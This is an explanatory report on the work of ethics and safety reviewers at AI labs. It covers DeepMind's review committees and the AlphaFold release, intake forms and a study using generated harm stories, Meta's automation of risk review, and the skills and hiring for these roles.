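# Ethics and safety reviewers in AI labs: their work, skills and teams, and the value of reviewing in groups

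## What is ethics and safety review in an AI lab?

Ethics and safety review is a structured examination of an AI project, model or partnership for possible harms and benefits, ending in advice or a decision. Some AI labs employ people to do this. In 2021, for example, a team at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, wanted to release AlphaFold, a system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Before the release, someone had to consider who might be harmed once anyone, including people with bad intentions, could use the predictions for free.

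*How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022), written by DeepMind staff, describes how the lab consulted more than 30 outside specialists in biology, biosecurity, bioethics, human rights and other fields. The lab was cautious at first, but the discussions persuaded it that AlphaFold would not make it meaningfully easier to do harm with proteins, because so many practical barriers stand in the way. DeepMind had also considered leaving out the predictions in which AlphaFold had low confidence, but the specialists convinced it to keep them, with clear labels, so that biologists could see which parts to trust. The lab's Institutional Review Committee, an internal group that met every two weeks, then endorsed a release plan that included open code, a free database and partnerships with researchers working on neglected diseases.

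A reviewer is a member of staff whose job is this kind of work. Google DeepMind's *AI Ethics & Safety Manager*, a job advertisement from 2024, describes one such job. The manager leads reviews together with the project team (the researchers, engineers or product staff whose work is under review) and writes an assessment of how the technology might affect society. The manager also advises the people involved and presents projects to the Responsibility and Safety Council, the later counterpart of the Institutional Review Committee. The listed duties do not include approving or stopping projects. Job titles are a poor way to recognise the role, because Google DeepMind's *Emerging Impacts Manager*, an advertisement from June 2026, lists nearly the same duties.

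### The jobs around it

Several other groups in a lab also work on harm, and outsiders easily confuse them with reviewers.

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them, and they produce technical methods, experiments and papers. An older company page, DeepMind's *Safety and Ethics*, describes a technical safety team with its own research agenda alongside a team of ethicists and policy researchers who studied effects on society. Reviewers turn to technical researchers when they need to know whether a model will behave reliably. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, the council evaluates the lab's research as well as its projects and collaborations, so it can also review safety experiments.

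Ethics and safety review is most closely related to model evaluation, which means testing a model to measure its capabilities or harmful behaviour. An evaluator might measure how often a model gives usable instructions for a cyberattack. A reviewer has to judge what that figure means for a particular release to particular users, and whether the benefits justify the risk. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) lists testing and launch review as separate layers of the company's process. One testing team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025 in which staff played the attacker. In practice the two roles overlap, since the reviewers described in the 2024 advertisement work closely with the evaluations team on the safety performance of models.

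Content moderators deal with what people post or generate once a product is in use. The term "ethics board" is confusingly broad. Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* uses it for any collective body meant to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour. This includes both DeepMind's committee and Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. After a launch, reviewers and moderators both want to know how people are using the product. Reviewers also depend on colleagues who write the rules that moderators and engineers apply. Google DeepMind advertised one such post, *AI Ethics and Safety Policy Researcher*, in the same team as the reviewers.

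Lawyers and compliance staff check whether rules permit something, while reviewers handle cases where something is legal but may still be a bad idea. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) quotes a tech worker who described this as doing the right thing "when the wrong thing is possible or easy and legal." Public policy staff deal with governments and campaigners. Labs do not always separate these functions. Another advertisement, for Google DeepMind's *Senior Standards and Governance Manager*, describes a role that combines turning new standards into launch practice with bringing outside policymakers and the lab's scientists together. As legislators write more rules for AI, some questions that reviewers now treat as ethics will presumably become compliance questions.

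### Research ethics committees, and what they miss

Universities and hospitals had reviewers long before AI labs did. Their research ethics committees review research before it starts, traditionally to protect human subjects. Americans call such a committee an institutional review board. The name is easy to confuse with that of DeepMind's old committee, which had a much wider remit.

These committees grew out of medical scandals. In one, the US Public Health Service and the Tuskegee Institute studied untreated syphilis in Black men for 40 years, deceived the participants about the experiment and did not give them the cure when one became available. A 1974 US law required board approval for human subjects research funded by the federal health department, and in 1991 the government extended the rule to all federally funded human subjects research. The committees' questions still reflect that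 history. They ask whether the participants consented, whether the researchers will keep their data private, and whether the benefits justify the risk to the participants.

Suppose a company trains a face recognition system on photographs from the public web. Nobody has taken part in an experiment. The US rules have exceptions for publicly available data, privately funded research and new analysis of existing datasets, so the project could escape review on any of these grounds. Even a committee that reviewed it would normally do so once, before the work began, and would ask how the team planned to handle the data. The people most at risk are those a customer later uses the system on, who are not research subjects.

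The most thorough study of this mismatch is the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022). It draws on a literature review, workshops in May 2021 with 42 members of public and private research institutions, and interviews with eight experts. It separates harm to research participants from questions of research integrity, such as fabricated data, and from effects on society. Traditional committees deal with harm to participants, leave integrity mostly to journals and whistleblowers, and have neither the remit nor the frameworks to judge effects on society. As a result, university committees have let through image recognition projects that claimed to identify homosexuality or criminality from pictures.

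Lack of resources makes this worse. Committee members often work unpaid, and many have no training in AI. The reviewed literature also shows committees reaching inconsistent decisions on similar cases. Some committees waive review if a team anonymises its data after collection, although other researchers have shown that combining datasets can reveal people's identities.

Participants from industry told the Ada Lovelace Institute that company committees took a broader view than academic ones and had more money and staff. One company ran a separate process for research without human subjects, to assess its wider impact and whether it fitted the company's public commitments. Another let teams return for review at several stages, including after publication, to check whether the feared effects had occurred. Some committees could only make recommendations, while others could halt a project or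 send it back a stage.

None of the company committees in the study had a lay member or an external expert, so employees alone decided what counted as a risk. Companies sometimes consulted outside experts but often required them to sign non-disclosure agreements with heavy penalties, which is a lot to ask of a small charity or a community group.

The study's findings on universities are more trustworthy than those on companies, because the researchers could compare participants' accounts of universities with decades of published research. For companies, they had little beyond participants' accounts and the companies' own articles, and they acknowledge that such claims are hard to verify. The study covered only the UK, Europe and the United States.

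### DeepMind's early ethics bodies

DeepMind has the longest public history of any lab in this account, starting with the ethics and safety board that Google agreed to set up as part of its deal to buy the company in January 2014. The public learned of the agreement through a leak, and almost nothing is known about the board. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor, told The Guardian that to the best of his knowledge Google had not made the highest offer, and that DeepMind chose Google partly because of the board.

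Three years later, DeepMind still would not name the board's members or describe what they discussed. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had said in January 2016 that the board was internal, had convened, and had so far served mainly to educate its members. When The Guardian asked in January 2017 whether that was still true, a spokesperson talked about bringing in independent experts from outside AI, which seems inconsistent with an internal board. Later that year Mustafa Suleyman, another founder, told Wired UK that the board concentrated on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, which he said was 10 to 30 years away. If so, the board was probably not reviewing the projects that DeepMind was about to release.

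DeepMind's health unit, founded in February 2016 to work with British hospitals, took the opposite approach. It appointed nine outside reviewers, including the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*, who first met that June. According to the panel's first annual report (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2017), members signed no secrecy agreement and could speak to the press whenever they liked. They chose their own topics and controlled a budget of £50,000 a year, which they used to hire experts without asking DeepMind's permission. Suleyman admitted in the same report that the company's lawyers "took a little more convincing" about the lack of a secrecy agreement. The panel chose to examine a subject that was awkward for DeepMind, its use of patient data from the Royal Free Hospital in London, which the panel called the most important question before it. The panel was the most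 open arrangement in DeepMind's early history, but it covered only one unit, and Google was closing it down by April 2019, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*.

In October 2017 DeepMind added a research unit, DeepMind Ethics & Society. Legassick and Harding (2017), in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, said it would help technologists put ethics into practice and help society anticipate the effects of AI. It started with eight full-time researchers and six outside fellows, and planned to publish all its research. Such research is a different job from reviewing a company's releases, and Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* pointed out that nothing suggested the unit would examine DeepMind's own work.

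### The "ethics owners"

By the late 2010s other technology companies were also hiring for ethics, and Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd named the new staff "ethics owners". In corporate speech, to "own" something is to be responsible for it across departments, usually without doing all of the work yourself. Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees and headquarters or sizeable offices in California, and combined the interviews with their own fieldwork in the industry. Most of the 17 had a strong technical background. Two had no supervisory role and had simply taken up ethics as a cause.

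The term "ethics owner" covers more than reviewers. One ethics owner gave conference talks, ran workshops and wrote academic papers as well as overseeing products. She also turned the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a practical guide for screening out problematic customers, which is much closer to review.

Metcalf and colleagues noticed that the interviewees struggled to say what their companies meant by ethics, or where it belonged among the existing legal, safety, policy, research and content moderation teams. In practice, they looked for gaps and treated ethics as whatever the company was not yet doing but could do within limits the business had already set. One of them explained, "Ethics ... never makes you money but ethics can save you a lot of money."

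The paper's main warning is therefore that a company that builds software with checklists and standard procedures will want to handle ethics the same way, and that a completed checklist can make it look as if somebody has dealt with the problem. The warning is fair, but 17 interviews can show only that this pressure exists, not how often it spoils a review. Also, not all the interviewees worked at AI labs, where a reviewer may be reviewing an unfinished research project with no customers yet.

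### What outsiders can see

Most reviews are confidential because companies want to protect trade secrets and avoid tipping off rivals. Those are real reasons, but the secrecy leaves very little to study. The Ada Lovelace Institute found no corporate AI lab that had published its policies and criteria for ethical review.

Even for AlphaFold, the best-documented case, outsiders cannot tell whether the review changed how the release handled viral proteins. Hassabis told reporters that DeepMind had made adjustments after the risk assessment, to be "careful" with viral proteins. A spokesperson later said the company had left them out for technical reasons, according to TIME's *Google's AI Lab, DeepMind, Offers 'Gift to Humanity' with Protein Structure Solution*.

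The sources are also less independent than they look. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites DeepMind's post about AlphaFold as an example of good practice, and Dawn Bloxwich, who co-wrote that post, is on the Institute's list of workshop participants and interviewees. The overlap is understandable, since few people do this work and researchers can only interview those willing to talk, but two accounts of the same committee should not count as two separate confirmations.

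Labs publish some safety material before or around a release. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (2024), for example, is the company's own account of how it weighed the model's biological risks. Publication is voluntary and can be delayed. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the model had been tested beforehand, but a week after that statement the company had still not published a model card, the short document that describes a model and its tests. The eventual card was six pages long, and an AI governance expert quoted by Fortune called it "meager". A fuller card would have helped people judge the model, but it would still have included little about the review, such as what objections the reviewers raised and who overruled them.

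The most informative cases are the hardest to find because, as Metcalf and colleagues observe, companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch. The public hears instead about scandals and successful releases. The Ada Lovelace Institute asked corporate labs to publish how many studies their committees had approved, amended and rejected, and why. Without such figures, nobody outside a lab can work out how often its reviewers say no.

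## What does a reviewer do, from first contact with a project to follow-up?

Three Google DeepMind job advertisements from 2024 to 2026 list the same core duties for a reviewer. The reviewer leads reviews and presents them to the Responsibility and Safety Council, works with the staff who test models, runs workshops and consults outside experts. After a project ends, the reviewer follows what happens to it. The reviewer also writes up good practice for later projects and looks for questions that need more research.

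Some details of the reviewer's work have changed across Google DeepMind's job advertisements. In *AI Ethics & Safety Manager*, from 2024, the reviewer assesses the company's technology in general. In *Operational Ethics & Safety Manager*, from 2025, the reviewer concentrates on science projects and also helps the company prepare for new AI capabilities, including artificial general intelligence. The post advertised in June 2026 is no longer specific to science, but it keeps the preparation for new capabilities and adds that the reviewer should "engage early with model teams". In the first two advertisements, the reviewer monitors projects to understand their impact. In the 2026 advertisement, the reviewer should also use the findings to improve how the company assesses its next projects.

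Those are sensible additions, but an advertisement only shows what managers want from a new employee. The person they hire might spend most of the week preparing for council meetings and rarely follow up on projects. The differences may also reflect the individual vacancies more than the company, since perhaps the team just needed a scientist in 2025.

### Intake and sorting

A review begins with intake, when the project team tells the reviewers what it is building. The reviewers need to know what the system does, who will use it and who else it might affect. They then decide how much scrutiny the project needs, from a quick check to a full review with outside experts.

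Many companies collect this information on a form. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces part of Microsoft's form (RAI stands for "responsible AI"). The form lists fairness goals, such as serving different groups of people equally well. For each goal, the team names the people the system will affect, identifies the demographic groups that need attention and explains what might happen to them. For a tool that turns doctors' speech into medical notes, the form should lead the team to ask whether the tool understands doctors with strong accents, and what happens to a patient when it mishears a dose.

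If a goal does not apply, the team enters "N/A". Every form needs this option, but it is also the easiest way for a review to fail. The people filling in the form know the project best and usually want to move ahead. If they describe the system too narrowly, the reviewers may classify it as low-risk and never look at it again. The description can also become outdated, for example when a research prototype becomes a product.

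Kavukcuoglu and colleagues say that DeepMind began to analyse AlphaFold's practical implications while it was preparing for the 2020 round of CASP, a biennial contest to predict protein structures that laboratories have only recently worked out by experiment. DeepMind released the system to the wider community in 2021, so there was time for the findings to affect the release.

### The first conversations

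The reviewer next talks to the project team, using the form as a starting point. By the end, the reviewer should have a list of questions and some idea of who can answer them. The reviewer also needs to find out what the team can still change. Early on, the team may not have decided what data to train on or who will have access. A week before launch, the realistic choices are to go ahead, delay, or add a warning.

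For AlphaFold, the questions were how it could speed up biological research, what unintended consequences it might have, and how DeepMind could share it responsibly. The lab realised that many of the risks and opportunities lay in fields where it had little expertise. That is useful to discover at this stage, because finding and briefing outside experts takes time.

These conversations depend on the team taking the questions seriously. Reviewers do not build the system themselves, so they rely on the team to mention things like an odd result or a customer's unusual request. If team members think ethics has nothing to do with their project, they may answer politely but leave out what the reviewer most needs to know.

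### Teams that think review does not concern them

Nahar, Yang and colleagues saw this at a technology organisation trying to introduce responsible AI practices in all its teams. In 2023 they sat in on 15 meetings and working sessions, about 22 hours, and interviewed five staff. The organisation had a committed governance team, which wrote templates, ran training and coached people individually. Most data scientists still did the minimum. One skipped the sections of a template on fairness and validation and filled in only the part about data sources, which she needed for her immediate task. Another team completed its templates after the work, to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked one data scientist about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately replied that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project."

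The researchers suspected that news coverage was part of the problem, because staff had heard so much about race and gender bias that they assumed a project with no obvious connection to either was fine. So they built a system that uses a language model to invent stories about the practitioner's own project. These "sticky stories" are meant to be concrete, severe, surprising, diverse and relevant. In one, a company uses AI to decide which lifts to repair first. Only one employee uses the accessible lift, so the system keeps putting off its repairs until the lift breaks down with him inside.

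The researchers tested the idea with 31 practitioners, though a software fault left usable data from only 29. They advertised the study as one about evaluating machine learning in general, because a study about ethics would have attracted people who already cared about it. Each participant looked for possible harms from one of their own projects, using two fairness goals from Microsoft's guide. Everyone worked on the first goal without stories. For the second, the researchers randomly gave some participants two sticky stories and others two ordinary stories of about the same length, which a language model had written from a single simple prompt.

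| Average per participant | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the first task (no stories) | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on the second task (with stories) | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| New categories of harm found in the second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |
| New subcategories of harm found in the second task | 0.54 | 1.88 |

The group with sticky stories happened to be quicker on the first task, which exaggerates its threefold increase in time. The difference between the groups was still large after Nahar and colleagues adjusted for this. Participants spent some of the extra time reading, since they could ask for more stories, and one spent 31 minutes working through five.

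The new categories of harm are stronger evidence than the time spent on the task, because a confused person can also take a long time. One participant, who worked on code generation, said the usual examples of bias had nothing to do with that field and listed no harms in the first task. The participant called the sticky stories "very implausible" but then conceded that a model could learn to favour code written by English speakers. People in the other group tended to skim, and one asked whether they could copy and paste a story into the form.

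Everyone did the task without stories first, so some of each person's improvement could have come from practice. Practice does not explain the gap between the groups, though, because they had the same amount of it. A bigger worry is that participants were thinking aloud in front of a researcher, and people probably try harder when someone is watching. The study also tested only a single session, and stories that surprise a team at first may become tiresome over repeated reviews.

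The evidence that anyone changed their work afterwards is weak. The researchers contacted 25 participants two months later and heard back from nine. The six who had seen sticky stories described changes such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection, while none of the other three reported a concrete change. People who had changed their work were presumably more likely to reply.

A reviewer should arrive with a specific story about the project rather than a general talk about bias. The five participants who were already enthusiastic about responsible AI found about as many harms with either kind of story, so reviewers should focus their effort on people who are less enthusiastic. The stories can get a team thinking, but they are a bad way to decide which risks deserve the most work, because the system deliberately picks the most severe harms, and a severe harm may be very unlikely.

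### Test results and outside advice

Once the team and the reviewer have agreed on the questions, the reviewer collects evidence, some of it from colleagues who run model evaluations. All three advertisements describe the reviewer working with other safety staff to judge how safely models perform, and Google DeepMind asked for technical knowledge of AI models for this purpose in its 2025 post. The reviewer should learn what the tests found and which questions they left unanswered.

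Tests often measure something slightly different from what the reviewer needs to know. CASP showed DeepMind how accurate AlphaFold was, which mattered a great deal to biologists, but it could not show whether somebody might use accurate predictions to cause harm, or what practical obstacles that person would face. Test results may also no longer apply if the team keeps changing the model afterwards.

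Outside experts can fill some of the gaps. The more than 30 specialists whom DeepMind consulted about AlphaFold kept returning to three themes.

One issue was the balance between benefit and harm. The specialists eased DeepMind's worries about misuse, and many argued strongly for free and widespread access. They also warned that future advances would need their own careful evaluation. A favourable review of one system should not automatically cover its successors, and DeepMind did assess the biological risks of AlphaFold 3 separately.

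Experimental biologists also explained that they needed to know how far to trust each part of a prediction, so that they could use the reliable parts and turn to other methods for the rest. DeepMind's original idea was to leave out the low-confidence predictions, which would have kept people from relying on bad ones but also thrown away useful information. TNW's *Inside Google DeepMind's approach to AI safety* (2023) explains that low confidence from AlphaFold is a good sign that a protein, or part of it, has no fixed shape. A reviewer without a background in biology could easily have approved the omission as the cautious, responsible choice.

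The last theme was fairness between fields of research. Free access most helps laboratories that already have the money and staff to use it. Diseases that mainly affect poor countries often get less research funding than they should, so the specialists encouraged DeepMind to give the researchers who study them practical help as well as the data.

All three themes pushed DeepMind towards releasing more or doing more. The published account contains no example of the advisers persuading the lab to hold something back, except possibly in the case of the viral proteins. The advisers may well have been right, but because their ethical advice largely matched the lab's wish to share a famous result, the AlphaFold case shows little about what happens when the two conflict.

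The account also comes from DeepMind. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues do not name the specialists or say how the lab chose them. They write that "many" argued for free access, but not whether others disagreed or why. Biologists who wanted to use the predictions had an interest in wide access, so it would help to know how many advisers were biologists and how many worked on biosecurity.

Choosing the experts is therefore one of a reviewer's more important tasks. Experts can only comment on what the company reveals, and the company may ask them too late for their advice to matter. DeepMind appears to have seen some of these problems, since it said afterwards that it wanted a wider range of outside input at every stage.

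### The written assessment and the committee

The reviewer now has to turn test results, expert opinions and notes from conversations into an assessment that busy people can use. The assessment needs to explain what the technology does, who could benefit or suffer, how likely those effects are, and what the team could do about them. It should also record where the evidence is weak and who disagreed. Google DeepMind wanted its 2024 recruit to be able to communicate with executives "in tight turnaround times", which suggests that reviewers sometimes have to write assessments quickly.

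Summarizing the evidence can easily remove important caveats. For example, "Three of the experts thought misuse was unlikely, but none had seen the final model" can become "experts consider misuse unlikely". The project team can also get the wording softened, because the reviewer works closely with it and needs its cooperation next time. The team should still see the draft, because it will spot technical mistakes. A reasonable compromise is to let the team correct facts and to record any disagreement about the conclusions in the assessment.

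The reviewer then presents the project to the committee. The committee receives the assessment and usually a proposal from the team, and responds with advice or a decision. According to Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, members of DeepMind's earlier committee regularly suggested ways to spread a project's benefits more widely, recommended changing or slowing some areas of research, and identified projects that needed more outside consultation. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, co-wrote this account. TNW published much the same description after interviewing her in 2023, so the two articles amount to one source.

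For AlphaFold, the committee endorsed a set of releases. DeepMind published two papers in *Nature* with open source code, and soon afterwards put a version online where anyone could enter a protein sequence and get a predicted structure. It released a database of predicted structures with the European Bioinformatics Institute, a public body that biologists already relied on. The first version covered every protein in the human body, and by September 2022 the database held more than 200 million structures. The designers labelled the confidence level for each part of a prediction and took account of people with colour vision deficiency. DeepMind also partnered with a group looking for drugs against Chagas disease and leishmaniasis, and with a centre developing enzymes that break down plastic.

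The plan matches the advisers' three themes fairly closely. This could mean that the advice shaped the plan, or that the account was organised around what DeepMind eventually did. The reversal on low-confidence predictions is the best evidence that the advice had influence, because DeepMind admits it had been considering something else. The account does not mention a written assessment, options the committee rejected, or disagreement among its members.

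### Conditions and follow-up

A committee can approve a project on condition that the team does something first, such as adding a label, limiting who has access or running another test. A useful condition is one that somebody can check. "Test the colours with five people who have colour vision deficiency before launch" is much easier to enforce than "Consider the needs of disabled users", because it is obvious whether the team has done it. Each condition also needs a named person to check it, preferably someone outside the project team, since a team with a launch date will be tempted to decide it has done enough.

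After release, the reviewer should look at how people actually use the system, at complaints, and at signs of misuse. If the original assessment was wrong, the reviewer can ask the team to change the product or take the case back to the committee. In the job Google DeepMind advertised in 2026, the reviewer should also use what they learn to improve later assessments. For example, if reviewers keep predicting a harm that never happens, they can stop spending time on it.

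Follow-up is probably the easiest step to neglect, because the project team has moved on, the next review is due, and no scheduled meeting brings the released project up again. How a project was released also limits what a reviewer can do. A lab can withdraw a service that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall open source code that people have already downloaded.

DeepMind reported in 2022 that hundreds of thousands of people from more than 190 countries had visited the AlphaFold database and used the code. It said it knew of no misuse or harm and was continuing to pay close attention. This is only mildly reassuring, because the lab did not explain how it was looking for misuse, and someone using a protein structure to do harm would be unlikely to announce it.

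### Automating the review at Meta

All of this takes a lot of staff time. A research lab may be able to spare that time for a project like AlphaFold, but a company that constantly changes its products would find that harder. Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, says the company does tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. Most of them are probably much smaller than a review of a new AI system.

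Until 2025 people did almost all of this work. That May, Allyn and Bond (2025), who had seen internal company documents, reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* for the American broadcaster NPR that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Under the old system, risk assessors had to approve a product update before it could go out to billions of users. Under the new one, the product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the areas of risk and the requirements for addressing them. The team then confirms that it has met those requirements. People still review some projects, including those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default, and the product team decides which.

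Meta's main reason was speed. Protti told staff that the change would "simplify decision-making", and Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and auditing the results. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed NPR's description. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he told the IAPP, a professional association for privacy staff, in *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*. He said that people write rules in advance, such as when a product must delete data, and software applies them, while anything the system flags or the rules do not cover goes to a person. But he confirmed that teams would fill in a questionnaire and receive an instant decision.

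There is a good case for some of this automation. If 500 product changes raise the same question about deleting data, it makes little sense for people to work out the answer 500 times, and somebody will eventually forget a step. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for ten years, told NPR that automated flags could reduce duplicated work, as long as people checked the system.

The critics' first objection was that the plan went well beyond routine cases. The documents showed that Meta was considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and the spread of violent content and falsehoods. Sherman himself named AI governance and youth protection among the first areas where the new process would apply. *Does Meta Care About User Safety*, from the American privacy group EPIC, argues that AI cannot accurately assess risks that are partly social and partly technical,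 and that assessing them requires expertise from several disciplines.

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, was more concerned about the people filling in the questionnaire. He told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. He said earlier self-assessments had sometimes become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks." Krieger thought there was room to streamline reviews through automation, but he expected their quality to suffer if Meta automated too much.

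Much depends on whether a questionnaire can reliably identify low-risk cases. Rules work well for problems the company already understands, but they are much less useful when a change only looks routine. Recognising such changes is a large part of an experienced reviewer's job. The experiment with sticky stories gives some support to Krieger's view. Without stories, its participants listed fewer than two harms on average for their own projects, and six of the 29 listed none. An AI system that sees only answers like these will often have little information to work with. Meta's audits could catch some of the mistakes, but only after users have the feature.

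The change may affect Europeans less. An internal announcement said that Meta's headquarters in Ireland would keep control of decisions about products and user data in the European Union, which has stricter rules for online platforms.

In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), citing the New York Times, reports that most of those laid off had reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks. AI would now review low-risk updates, which people would audit later, and people would still review products with high or novel risks. In a memo, Protti credited the automated process with "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) also reports his explanation that the company needed fewer people in some roles because technology could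 now handle routine processes. This is hard to reconcile with Meta's earlier position, reported by IAPP, that the changes had nothing to do with replacing human reviews.

A 2020 order from the US Federal Trade Commission requires Meta to assess privacy and security risks for each new or modified product that uses consumer data, and to document its safeguards, according to EPIC's *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta's AI Chatbot Advertising*. The order helps explain why Meta has so many reviews to automate.

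By March 2026 Meta was presenting automation as a success. Protti (2026), in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta*, describes a system that fills in parts of intake forms that used to take experts hours, and scans product proposals for problems while engineers are still writing the code. If the scanning works, it is an improvement, because problems are easiest to fix at that stage. In most cases AI does a "first pass" and experts check it for accuracy. Protti wants manual work to be the "fallback" rather than the default. He writes that "the results are clear" but gives no figures for how many problems the system finds or misses, or how often experts overrule it.

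A few months later, on 7 July 2026, Meta launched an image generator that could use public Instagram accounts to make pictures. It withdrew the Instagram feature within days, after users and a Hollywood union complained about privacy, according to The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026). We can't blame automated review without knowing who or what had reviewed the feature. Human reviewers missed things as well. In May 2025, when automation was just starting, a former employee told NPR that outside scrutiny of Meta's new products "regularly finds issues the company should have taken more seriously".

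In August 2026, 19 members of Congress wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about the coming midterm elections. Their letter, Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin's *Meta Election Integrity Letter* (2026), lists the automation of risk review among their concerns and warns that fewer people inside Meta would be able to flag a threat to the elections before a change went live. Its 90% figure comes from the previous year's NPR report. The members asked Meta to answer nine questions by 18 September, on subjects from staffing to deepfakes, but none covers how the automated reviews work or how often they are wrong.

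## What skills does the work need, and who is hired?

Reviewers have to interpret test results, persuade busy engineers and write for executives, and few people start the job with training in all three. In *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, Rismani and Moon (2023) analysed 79 job postings from March 2020 to March 2022 and interviewed 14 people in the field to find out what employers were looking for. They define a responsible AI practitioner as anyone in industry whose job is to put AI ethics or safety principles into practice, which includes many people who never review a project.

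The researchers searched three job sites every two months but found so few relevant postings that they added some from mailing lists. They sorted the jobs into seven occupations.

| Occupation | Postings | Interviews | Main work | Skills employers wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researcher | 24 | 2 | Studies problems such as fairness, safety and privacy in AI systems | Programming, research, clear writing |
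| Researcher in law, philosophy or social science | 14 | 3 | Assesses ethics and impact, advises on policy | Research methods, some data analysis, knowledge of law, running discussions |
| Data scientist | 10 | 0 | Builds models and tests them for fairness and transparency | Statistics, programming, auditing |
| Engineer | 8 | 0 | Builds tools that test for bias and safety problems | Software development, machine learning |
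| Manager | 7 | 5 | Brings responsible AI practices into products or sets up company programmes | Business sense, juggling priorities, persuasion |
| Policy analyst | 4 | 1 | Interprets policy, applies it and talks to regulators | Knowledge of AI law, sound judgement |
| Director | 4 | 2 | Sets strategy for the whole company | Leadership, building relationships, technical and policy knowledge |

Rarer jobs, such as data ethicist or ethics consultant, accounted for a few more people and postings. The paper's counts do not quite add up to its totals.

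Researchers in law, philosophy or social science do the work most like a reviewer's. They carried out ethics or impact assessments and acted as go-betweens for the research, product, policy and legal teams. Managers come second, because they also had to get other people to change how they worked. Neither role matches exactly. For example, the researchers had to produce their own studies, which Google DeepMind's reviewers mostly leave to colleagues.

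Just over half of the 14 postings for these researchers required a PhD, and employers expected some programming and data analysis skills even from people whose subject was law or philosophy. Interviewees said this range of expertise was "very difficult to recruit".

The people hired had rather different backgrounds from those employers advertised for. One of the researchers had a law degree and a background in statistics, and another had a master's in cognitive systems. Employers advertising for managers mostly asked for technical degrees, but most of the five managers had studied something like philosophy, media or policy and had taught themselves AI ethics. The qualifications in this kind of advertisement are probably preferences rather than strict requirements.

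Most interviewees were specialists in one or two fields who had learned to work with people from others. They often described themselves as translators. A statistician may take "fairness" to mean that a model makes mistakes equally often for each group, while a lawyer may take it to mean that the company complies with discrimination law. If nobody notices the difference, both can leave a meeting believing they agreed.

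The study is limited to English-language data from North America and Europe, and Rismani and Moon found some interviewees through their own contacts. They also finished collecting data before ChatGPT came out. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of half a decade of empirical research, still cites the study.

A bigger problem is that the study shows which skills employers and practitioners valued, not which skills make reviews better. Rismani and Moon describe a standard five-step method for working out what a job requires, but they carried out only the first two steps, defining the job and identifying the skills. The third step is to check that those skills are the right ones.

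### What Google DeepMind asks for

Google DeepMind's advertisements for reviewers are more relevant, though there are only three, because the people hired will definitely be doing reviews. In 2024 the company asked for experience with AI and society, which could come from governance, policy, legal or research work. It did not ask for any particular degree.

Google DeepMind asked for stronger academic qualifications for the policy researcher in the same team, who studies new risks and writes guidelines for other staff. It wanted a PhD or equivalent experience, as well as publications in top journals and conferences. The pay was nearly the same. The reviewer's base salary in the United States was $139,000 to $214,000 and the researcher's was $147,000 to $216,000, both with a bonus and shares. The two later advertisements for reviewers, both for jobs in London, gave no salary.

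All three advertisements mention technical knowledge of some kind. If the evaluations team reports that a model refused 98% of dangerous requests, for example, the reviewer should ask whether the testers gave up after one refusal or kept rephrasing the request, as a determined user would. The reviewer should also check that the team tested the version it plans to release. Neither check requires the reviewer to know how to build the model.

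The reviewer then has to explain the result in ten minutes to people with no background in testing. For someone deciding about a release, "If people make a million dangerous requests, 20,000 will get an answer" is more useful than "It refuses 98% of dangerous requests", which is the same fact but sounds more reassuring. Google DeepMind presumably had this skill in mind when it asked for people who could "distil sophisticated technical ideas to their essence".

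The lab also wants "executive stakeholder management skills", which reviewers do need. They have to be able to tell a senior manager that a launch should wait two weeks for another test, explain why, and offer an alternative if the manager says no. Some of the practitioners whom Rismani and Moon interviewed first had to justify the work itself, because colleagues asked them, "why do we need to pay for ethics assessments?" The policy analyst said the job required people to be "brave" and to keep challenging the status quo over a long time. None of Google DeepMind's advertisements mentions courage, but reviewers probably can't achieve much without sometimes annoying executives.

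In 2025 Google DeepMind was hiring someone to review science projects and required at least an undergraduate degree in physics, chemistry, biology, materials science or a related field. The degree is probably more useful for general skills, such as reading a scientific paper and knowing which specialist to call, than for expertise in one subject. If a system suggests new chemical compounds, a chemist can judge whether making one takes a specialist laboratory or ordinary equipment. But a physicist would also have met the requirement, and a physics degree is not much help in reviewing a project on proteins.

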